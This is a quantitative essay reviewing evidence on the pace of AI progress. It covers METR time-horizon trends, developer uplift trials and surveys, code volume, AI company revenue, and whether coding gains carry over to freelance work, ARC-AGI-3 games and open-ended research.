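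The arithmetic of trend lines supports this caution. Suppose eleven models come out two months apart and their horizons double every four months. If the last model's horizon is twice what the trend predicts, refitting the line to all eleven shortens the doubling time only to about 3.7 months. If the last two horizons are each twice what the trend predicts, the doubling time falls to about 3.4 months. A line drawn through only the last two points of the first example would give a doubling time of 1.3 months.

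Opus 4.6 had the same problem to a lesser degree. It was slightly above the trend at 50% reliability, but on or just below it at 80%. The 3.6-month doubling time in November is also within the range METR had reported in January, from 2.9 months for the period since 2024 to 4.3 months for the period since 2023. So Mythos doesn't seem to have begun a much steeper trend, though the change of task suite makes the comparison imprecise.

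### Whether growth must become faster than exponential

Many forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last. Todd gives the usual reason, that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. If an agent makes one serious mistake for every hour the task would take a human, and repairs 90% of its mistakes, one goes unrepaired every 10 hours. At a repair rate of 95% the interval is 20 hours, at 99% it is 100, and at 99.9% it is 1,000. Steady progress towards a 100% repair rate would therefore make the horizon grow faster and faster.

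Another argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI that matches people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. But people also fail at long projects, and METR counts only successful attempts when it times a task. An AI exactly as good as METR's contractors would therefore have a finite 50% horizon, at the task length where half of them fail.

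A reader of Todd's essay had changed their mind over the previous six months and now thought that long tasks need different skills, each of which AI has to learn. For example, a junior programmer who can add a major feature in a few weeks may not plan a million-line project over several years as well as a senior one. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also supports this view. If long tasks differed from short ones only in length, with a constant risk of failure per hour, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one. It was less than a fifth for GPT-5 and about a twelfth for Opus 4.6, so tasks of the same length must differ greatly in how hard they are for AI.

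The data haven't settled whether the horizon is growing exponentially or faster. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola for models up to March 2025, but Epoch AI's later test left both possibilities open. The fast curve in *AI 2027* has failed. A reply to tdo pointed out that it reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 was at 25 minutes that August, and Opus 4.6 was at about an hour the following February. Milder acceleration is much harder to test. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then after almost 11 months the horizon is only 0.4 doublings ahead of steady growth, well within the error for a single model.

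But the difference matters a great deal in longer forecasts. Suppose full automation of coding needs a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours. Reaching that from a 40-hour horizon takes nine doublings. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, all nine take 32 months at a constant pace, 22 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, and 49 months if each is 10% longer.

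The AI Futures Project's model includes a parameter for this. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa notes that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine such a parameter, and would rather estimate how much AI speeds up real work.

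### A forecast without time horizons

Kwa's alternative has 8 parameters, where the AI Futures Project's model has 33, and doesn't use time horizons at all. The share f of AI research tasks that AI can do depends on effective compute E:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v (ln E − ln E₅₀)))

E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further progress extends that share. Kwa assumes that effective compute must grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise f from 50% to 73%. Software efficiency S then improves at the rate

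(L / (1 − f))^a × C^z × S^(1 − b)

where L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and a, z and b are constants. The first term reflects people moving to whatever AI can't yet do. If AI does three-quarters of the tasks, each remaining task gets four times as many people. The constant b makes further improvement harder as the easy ideas run out.

Kwa deliberately made the model conservative by assuming that doublings never speed up and that AI never quite automates everything. Its median date for 99% automation was still in 2032. A simplified version without the feedback helps explain that date. Kwa estimated that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and that software improves fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. With f at 37.5% and v's effect in the middle of its range, reaching 99% takes about 5.7 years. At the ends of that range,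 it takes 3 or 8.4 years.

Dropping the assumption of ever-faster doublings doesn't by itself justify very late dates. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. But Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the exercise. The least certain input is how effective compute turns into automation of real tasks, which time horizons were supposed to help estimate.

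### Errors in the human times

METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the task lengths in the whole suite come from an expert's judgement.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in late November with these uncertainties included. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who failed, whom METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task length were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same.

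An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. Suppose the horizon seems to have doubled five times in 20 months, but METR's estimates are double the true length for the longest tasks and correct for the short ones. Then the horizon doubled only four times, and the doubling time would be five months instead of four. The trend could also be steeper than it seems. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors, those tasks would look shorter than they would be for an average contractor. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this and asked METR for the data.

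*WeirdML Time Horizons* makes a separate estimate, using a language model's guesses of how long a typical AI researcher would need for each task without AI help. Its doubling time is about five months, close to METR's, but its horizons are almost four times as long. The similar doubling time is some evidence that the trend doesn't depend on METR's contractors, while the difference in horizons is good evidence against taking any particular number of hours literally.

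Even if task times were measured perfectly, hours might not be the right scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that ability scores lack meaningful intervals. This objection can apply to hours too, because they measure how long a task takes people, and its difficulty for AI may rise unevenly with length. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily with each doubling outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

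This makes the recent acceleration look more real. The horizon doubled about every 5.7 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though much of that growth was across the easy stretch. It doubled about every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, and all of that growth was above the easy stretch. Progress measured by difficulty for AI therefore sped up by more than the horizons alone suggest.

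### Passing the tests and doing the job

METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions a stranger can follow and results a program can score. Real projects have other requirements. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* reports that on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software repairs, human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. METR also found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result.

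If maintainers rejected half of all passing code whatever the length of the task, an agent working at its 50% horizon would produce acceptable code only a quarter of the time, and no task would be short enough for it to reach 50%. This would mostly affect the level of the metric rather than its growth rate. If the rejected share stayed at half, the task length at which a quarter of the code was acceptable would double as often as before. If the share fell, usable work would grow faster than METR's chart shows. Reviewers also send back people's first drafts, and agents can revise theirs.

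*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most damaging comparison, using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. These figures imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the same models, extrapolating METR's results through the Epoch Capabilities Index gives horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations predict. If that slower growth continued, it would be a better reason to expect later dates than the gap in horizon length is.

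Some of the gap may come from requests that no agent could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of real requests are impossible, perhaps because they depend on information the agent can't get. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others. On GPT-5's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under 5, but the 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to 88. On the flatter curve of Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would fall by a factor of 12. Impossible requests could account for a good part of a 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it. They also wouldn't explain slower growth unless they were becoming more common.

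Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR agrees that the chart doesn't show this, and its guide explains why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate every job. The chart should still affect people's forecasts unless they are certain that time horizons are unrelated to the milestone in question. Some sceptics disagree and think it should affect nobody's. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the horizon tracks progress towards an Automated Coder. If it does, learning that horizons double every 3.6 months instead of every seven might raise the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 from 30% to 55%. If it doesn't, the chance stays at 20%. The overall forecast should then rise from 23% to about 31%.

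## Developer speed, code volume and revenue

Time horizons measure what AI agents can do on test tasks, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Forecasters have therefore looked for signs of automation in ordinary work: how much faster developers work with AI, how much code they produce, and how much customers pay for AI.

### Trials with and without AI

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's work. Someone who needs ten hours for a job without AI and eight hours with it has an uplift of 1.25. The most reliable way to measure it is to randomize when people may use AI.

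Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial for METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from mature projects, on which they had worked for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84.

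These developers knew their code unusually well, and the trial ended before agents became useful, so it is poor evidence about AI in 2026. It is much more useful as evidence that self-reports can mislead. If METR had relied on the developers' own estimates, it would have reported an uplift of 1.25, when AI had actually slowed them down.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI now cut task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. These results amount to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, and both confidence intervals include zero effect.

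METR thinks both figures are too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the study. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, particularly after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

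Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the gain from AI. Suppose a developer has ten hours of work, and AI saves 4% of the time on seven of those hours but does the other three hours' work ten times as fast. The whole job takes 7 × 0.96 + 3 / 10 = 7.02 hours, an uplift of 1.42. If the developer submits only the first seven hours of work to the trial, the measured uplift will be 1.04.

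Two smaller problems were that one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and that people running several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR has considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to join. Such trials get harder to run as AI gets more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

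### What developers report

Records of people's work with agents are easier to collect. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. The implied time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true productivity gain and thinks the gain is substantially lower.

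One reason is that people using AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that hardly matters to the project. METR therefore asked about the value of people's work as well as its speed in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for three questions about value.

METR's median respondent also put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5x by March 2027.

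Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, so the sample may be far from typical. METR examined seven respondents who reported a gain in value of 10x or more in at least two answers. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew the results of the first trial.

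The highest estimates come from Anthropic. According to a comment on Redwood Research's post, an early survey of 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6 found gains between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152%. The 4x figure that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average, so a few enthusiasts are unlikely to account for it.

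Anthropic later said that a March poll of 130 research staff had asked about output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median was also about 4x, which makes it less likely that staff were counting work they would otherwise have skipped. The company still expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

The word "uplift" is also ambiguous. A fourfold uplift could mean that a company is as productive as if its staff worked four times as fast, or as if it had four times as many staff. Redwood Research considers the second kind much less valuable. Four times as many people can't finish a chain of dependent steps four times as soon.

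METR reviewed how Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report and found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommends that companies ask about value and survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people using the tools.

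### Eight times as much code

Code volume can be measured without relying on developers' impressions of their own speed. By May 2026, Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase. The percentage depends heavily on which code is counted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of merged code at the time nearer 50%. The share came closer to 90% only when the count included scripts that people run once and throw away.

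A high share of AI-written code doesn't imply a high uplift either. A developer who spends as long instructing and correcting an agent as they would have spent typing the code has an uplift of 1, even if the agent writes every line.

Output per person is more informative. Kwa argues that the eightfold rise since 2024 in the code Anthropic's engineers merge each day implies an uplift above 2, using a standard formula from economics:

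research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code grows by a factor M while other work stays the same, then

uplift = M^β

With half of researchers' time spent on coding, the uplift is √8, or 2.83.

Extra code may be useless without more thinking to go with it, so Kwa tested a more general formula, and the estimated overall uplift hardly changed. If code and other work need each other, people will move time from coding to other work, so producing eight times as much code requires each hour of coding to yield 23 times as much. The time they free makes the overall uplift 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend 83% of their time coding, each hour of coding will yield 4.8 times as much, and the uplift will be 2.91. In a version where AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the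 uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 50% after asking around. The uplift is 1.87 if β is 30% and 4.29 if it is 70%. The simple formula gives an uplift above 2 only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding.

The eightfold figure may also be too high. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing 8 by 1.83 to correct for this gives 4.4 times as much code and an uplift close to 2. But Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so more verbose code probably doesn't explain much of the later rise.

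Some of the new code is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have had AI diagram every dependency in a project and redo an entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. People may also write more code than their research needs because working with agents is fun. However, the calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with other work, and an uplift of only 1.3x there would raise the result from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, though others at METR disagree with the argument. Given this estimate, METR's survey and Greenblatt's earlier guess of 1.55x, an uplift between 1.5x and 2.5x seems most likely for mid-2026.

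An uplift of 2.5 for researchers would not make AI progress 2.5 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

People outside the companies can follow a cruder measure, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects. GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025, or 19 million a week. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, 14 times as many. Agents may save their work much more often than people do, so the increase is better evidence that developers are using agents than that they are producing 14 times as much software.

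### A forecast from three numbers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project turned uplift into a simple forecast for the Automated Coder (AC). It assumes that the extra output from AI, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes sense because AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1, not 0. The time until the milestone is then

time = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

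Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The extra output, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19, and this takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings. At five months each, the doublings would take about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, AC would arrive in May 2028.

AI reaches AC, the milestone at which it matches a staff of human coders, only once it can do the coding tasks that are hardest for it. By then it should be doing the easier ones extremely fast, so a company that still had people to help with the hard tasks would get a very large speedup. This is why the estimated uplift at AC is as high as 20. The group's full model puts it at 32, but Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because AI can reach AC while doing some tasks less efficiently than people.

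The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift now 1.5 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift now 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Doubling time 20 months | 85 | September 2033 |
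| Uplift at AC 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift at AC 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The doubling time matters most, because the wait is proportional to it. The other two inputs affect only the number of doublings. If developers report twice as much extra output as they gain, correcting for this adds one doubling, or five months. Present uplift has a large effect only if it is close to 1, as it was in the lower of the two results from METR's second trial.

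The doubling time is also the input with the least consistent evidence. The multiplier reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which means the gain above 1x doubled every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was above the usual trend in ability. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. METR's respondents reported a rise from 1.3x to 2x in a year, a doubling every seven months, and their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 implies a doubling every 20 months.

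The evidence from code volume is inconclusive. Applying Kwa's formula to Anthropic's last three quarterly figures gives uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. The extra output had a doubling time of 3.6 months over the half-year, but about eight months over the last quarter.

The respondents' forecast deserves the least weight, since people who misjudge their current uplift are unlikely to predict next year's accurately. Without it, the doubling times still range from two to eight months, and the dates from spring 2027 to mid-2029.

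Uplift may also not keep growing exponentially up to 20. At an uplift of 2, AI has removed half the time that coding takes, and at 20 it has removed 95%. If people still have to spend a tenth of the old time reviewing code and deciding what to build, uplift can never exceed 10, however fast the AI is. Anthropic has already found that human review is a bottleneck, though it has begun giving Claude some of the reviewing. In the full model, by contrast, AI eventually takes over every coding task, so doubling times shorten as AC approaches. Partly for that reason, Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, six months before the simple model's date.

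People can soon check the model's predictions. With Kokotajlo's inputs, uplift should be 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November.

### Revenue

Customers' payments are harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. In discussing their first forecast of 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had suggested watching whether AI coding would soon earn more than all software engineers combined. By August they had added revenue to their model. They found that the leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

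revenue = present revenue × 10^((ECI − present ECI) / 15)

Revenue therefore doubles with every 4.5-point rise in the index. The index was at about 161 and rising 15 points a year, so the formula gives tenfold revenue growth a year. Because the formula ties revenue to ability rather than to the date, a shortage of data centres that slowed the index would also slow the forecast growth in revenue. The group expected growth to slow anyway and used five- to sevenfold a year.

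The forecast also depends on a guess about an AI company's annual revenue when it reaches AC. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). If AC corresponds to $1 trillion a year, Anthropic would reach it in 14 months with tenfold annual growth, or in 20 months with fivefold annual growth. If AC corresponds to $3 trillion, the same growth rates would take 20 and 29 months. The method's main weakness is that nobody has much basis for choosing between these thresholds.

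Revenue depends on more than how capable a company's models are. A company can raise it by moving chips from research to serving customers, which would slow progress. Revenue also changes when a company cuts prices, wins customers from a rival or runs out of computing to sell. Even with the same models, sales may grow every month because more businesses have learned to use them. In the year to September 2026, the number of Anthropic's customers paying at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900.

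Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how hard these influences are to separate. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, when it rose 144%. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. The company was also renting expensive computing capacity at short notice, which suggests that a chip shortage may have held back sales.

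The slowdown in quarterly revenue growth from 144% to 47% should hardly change a forecast. Growth of 47% a quarter is 4.6-fold a year, only slightly below the range that the AI Futures Project had already assumed. The second quarter's growth of 144% is equivalent to 35-fold a year, which nobody expected to last. Over the two quarters together, revenue grew at a rate of almost 13-fold a year.

More recent figures are consistent with this. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calculates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of about 4.9-fold a year. Anthropic calculates the run rate by multiplying usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month can inflate it. Annualizing the third quarter's actual revenue gives $68 billion. Anthropic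 warned that growth in the run rate would slow, possibly sharply, but it is about to sell shares and so has legal reasons to include such a warning whatever it expects.

Several quarters in a row of revenue growth at 20% or less, about twofold a year, would suggest either that customers had found the limits of what the models could do for them or that the index had stopped tracking useful ability. This would be especially true if Anthropic had chips to spare and prices were steady.

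### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | Likely bias | Delay | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | Too low, because keen users and suitable tasks drop out | Several months | High: METR publishes its data |
| Surveys | Too high, especially for speed | Weeks | Low inside companies, better when an outsider asks the questions |
| Code volume | Too high, because some of the code is padding or barely useful | Almost none | Low: companies choose what to count and when to publish it |
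| Revenue | Either direction | A quarter or more, and longer for models a company keeps to itself | High for quarterly accounts, lower for run rates |

The trials and the surveys are biased in opposite directions, so they are more useful together than alone. Revenue can't show whether uplift is 1.5x or 2.5x, but it would be a good check on a claim of 10x.

A repeat of METR's survey, with the same people and the same questions about value, would be the best single measurement for revising a timeline, and METR hopes to run one. Suppose uplift was 2 in August 2026. If the extra output (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, uplift will be 5 in June 2027. If it doubles every 20 months, uplift will be 2.4. If the survey is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, a result of 5 would be roughly five times as likely under the five-month doubling as under the 20-month one. A forecaster who had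 thought the two equally likely should then put the faster one at about 84%. One quarter's revenue, or another rise in Anthropic's lines of code, could not justify a change that large.

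## Whether gains in coding carry over to other work

An AI company could automate all its programming and still need people to choose projects, interpret ambiguous experiments and deal with customers. Progress in coding therefore matters for later milestones, such as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), only to the extent that the ability carries over to other work. AI improved very quickly outside software in 2026, but mostly at tasks where it is clear when the work is done.

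### Why code is a favourable case

A computer can run a program's tests in seconds and report whether it passed, so AI companies can use reinforcement learning on a huge scale without having people grade the attempts. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), current models can automate a field if their training covers the necessary knowledge and the field provides exact feedback on what is correct. Creating that feedback is expensive, so the foundation expects companies to automate the most profitable fields first.

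Tests also help while the agent is working. Suppose an agent gets a job right in 10% of its attempts. With a reliable test and 20 attempts, it has an 88% chance of finding a correct answer, compared with 10% if it has no test and must submit its first attempt. If the test passes one in ten wrong answers, only 53% of the answers that pass will be right.

Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks this second benefit is the larger one. AI does far better when the agent can check its own work than when only the company can check it during training. The further drop in performance on tasks that nobody can check easily seems much smaller. Large software projects also divide into many small jobs, so an agent can do one while knowing little about the rest.

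Mathematics shares coding's advantage when a computer can check the proof. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means to write it so that software can verify every step. The result is remarkable, but it is weak evidence about work that software can't check this way.

### Months of software work, a week of research

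Greenblatt's argument concerns software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. In March 2026, Greenblatt put the 50% time horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected it to be only four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seemed to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. The same agent's horizon could therefore differ by a factor of 40 or more between two kinds of technical work, which is more than the horizon on software tasks grows in a year.

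The gains were much smaller in AI research. Greenblatt used the same setup that had produced 3 to 12 months of useful software work, but asked agents to improve an AI system that was already well optimized. They made between a few days' and slightly over a week's progress. They were poor at finding and choosing ideas, made small adjustments instead of real improvements, and spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

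AI's strengths in coding also suit some research work, such as building internal tools, writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment, or testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Greenblatt expects help with these tasks to speed up research moderately, until something else becomes the bottleneck.

If part of their work took almost no time or money, researchers would change their mix of work, which could make the speedup larger. As an extreme case, Greenblatt imagines AI that does easily checked software tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but is no better than today's AI at anything else. Research would probably still accelerate massively, perhaps through enormous numbers of small experiments. A more realistic version of the argument is that much of today's progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgement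 would still help a lot. This is the strongest reason to shorten a timeline because of coding alone, but nobody has measured how far companies could reorganize their research this way.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests a much wider range of work. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural drawings, product designs, videos and data analysis. Each project comes with the written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects had taken the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours.

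AI agents received the same brief and files as the professional. Three graders then compared each result with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most graders found the AI's work at least as good. Graders agreed 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average. Many failures were basic. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupted files in 18% of the AI results, missing or unfinished parts in 36% and poor quality in 46%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

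By November 2026, Anthropic had reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Success rates rose faster than the software trend would suggest. On GPT-5's curve from METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon adds 0.57 to the log odds of success. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have doubled about 3.5 times between the two results, raising a success rate of 2.5% to about 16%. On the flatter curve for Opus 4.6, the rate would have reached only 9%.

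Some of the extra gain probably came from fixing basic faults. An agent that learns to deliver complete files in the right format will pass many projects at once, but that gain can't be repeated. Some of the projects, such as interactive charts and web games, are also really programming tasks. Even so, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is hard to explain without a large improvement in work that no program could grade.

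The graders took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a result, so a person can check this work quickly even if a computer can't. A company could hire graders and train models on their verdicts. Progress on the index is therefore better evidence about well-specified professional work than about jobs whose quality becomes clear only after months.

The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results, as in search-engine marketing. It covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so a rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. TED-AI would have to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs.

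### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether AI can cope with something unfamiliar. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment. Each game has several levels, and the score for a completed level is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total. An agent that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

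When the games launched in March 2026, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation says that people can solve every game because at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it, but an average person would not score 100%.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 had reached 7.78% by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for that model on the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In November, Mowshowitz reported 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same setup.

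Scores are much higher when the system also preserves the model's reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9%, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a similar setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense long sessions. Part of the early failure therefore occurred because the test setup didn't preserve earlier reasoning, and the rise in scores since March overstates how much the models themselves improved.

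Coding ability contributed directly to some of these results. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The models scored about 99% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a coding agent that scored 75.56 on a contest's public leaderboard. The agent ran on a single graphics card, kept its discoveries in files, and did no training on the test games. It used an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters.

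Gains in coding can carry over to other work when an agent can turn an unfamiliar problem into a program and test it. This works well in a game, where every action has an immediate and repeatable result. A manager deciding whether to enter a new market gets one attempt and may wait years for the result. Systems designed for one benchmark can also fail to generalize. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a custom setup that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

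The games are new to the agent but easy to score, so companies can generate thousands of similar ones for training. The foundation thinks something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in a puzzle, although the mapping wasn't in its instructions.

Results on such games may be a poor guide to how well a model can do a job, as GPT-6 Astra illustrates. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, but completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the game results impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". The freelance results support that prediction for Astra, though Fable 5.2 scored twice as high two months later.

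### Open-ended work and the pace of organizations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast that transformation happens.

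*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished research papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, reports that the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

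The essay acknowledges that the reviewers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The sample was also only two papers. If agents could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time, both attempts would fail 49% of the time. At a success rate of 70%, both would fail only 9% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that these agents can't do such research reliably, but little evidence about whether they can do it occasionally.

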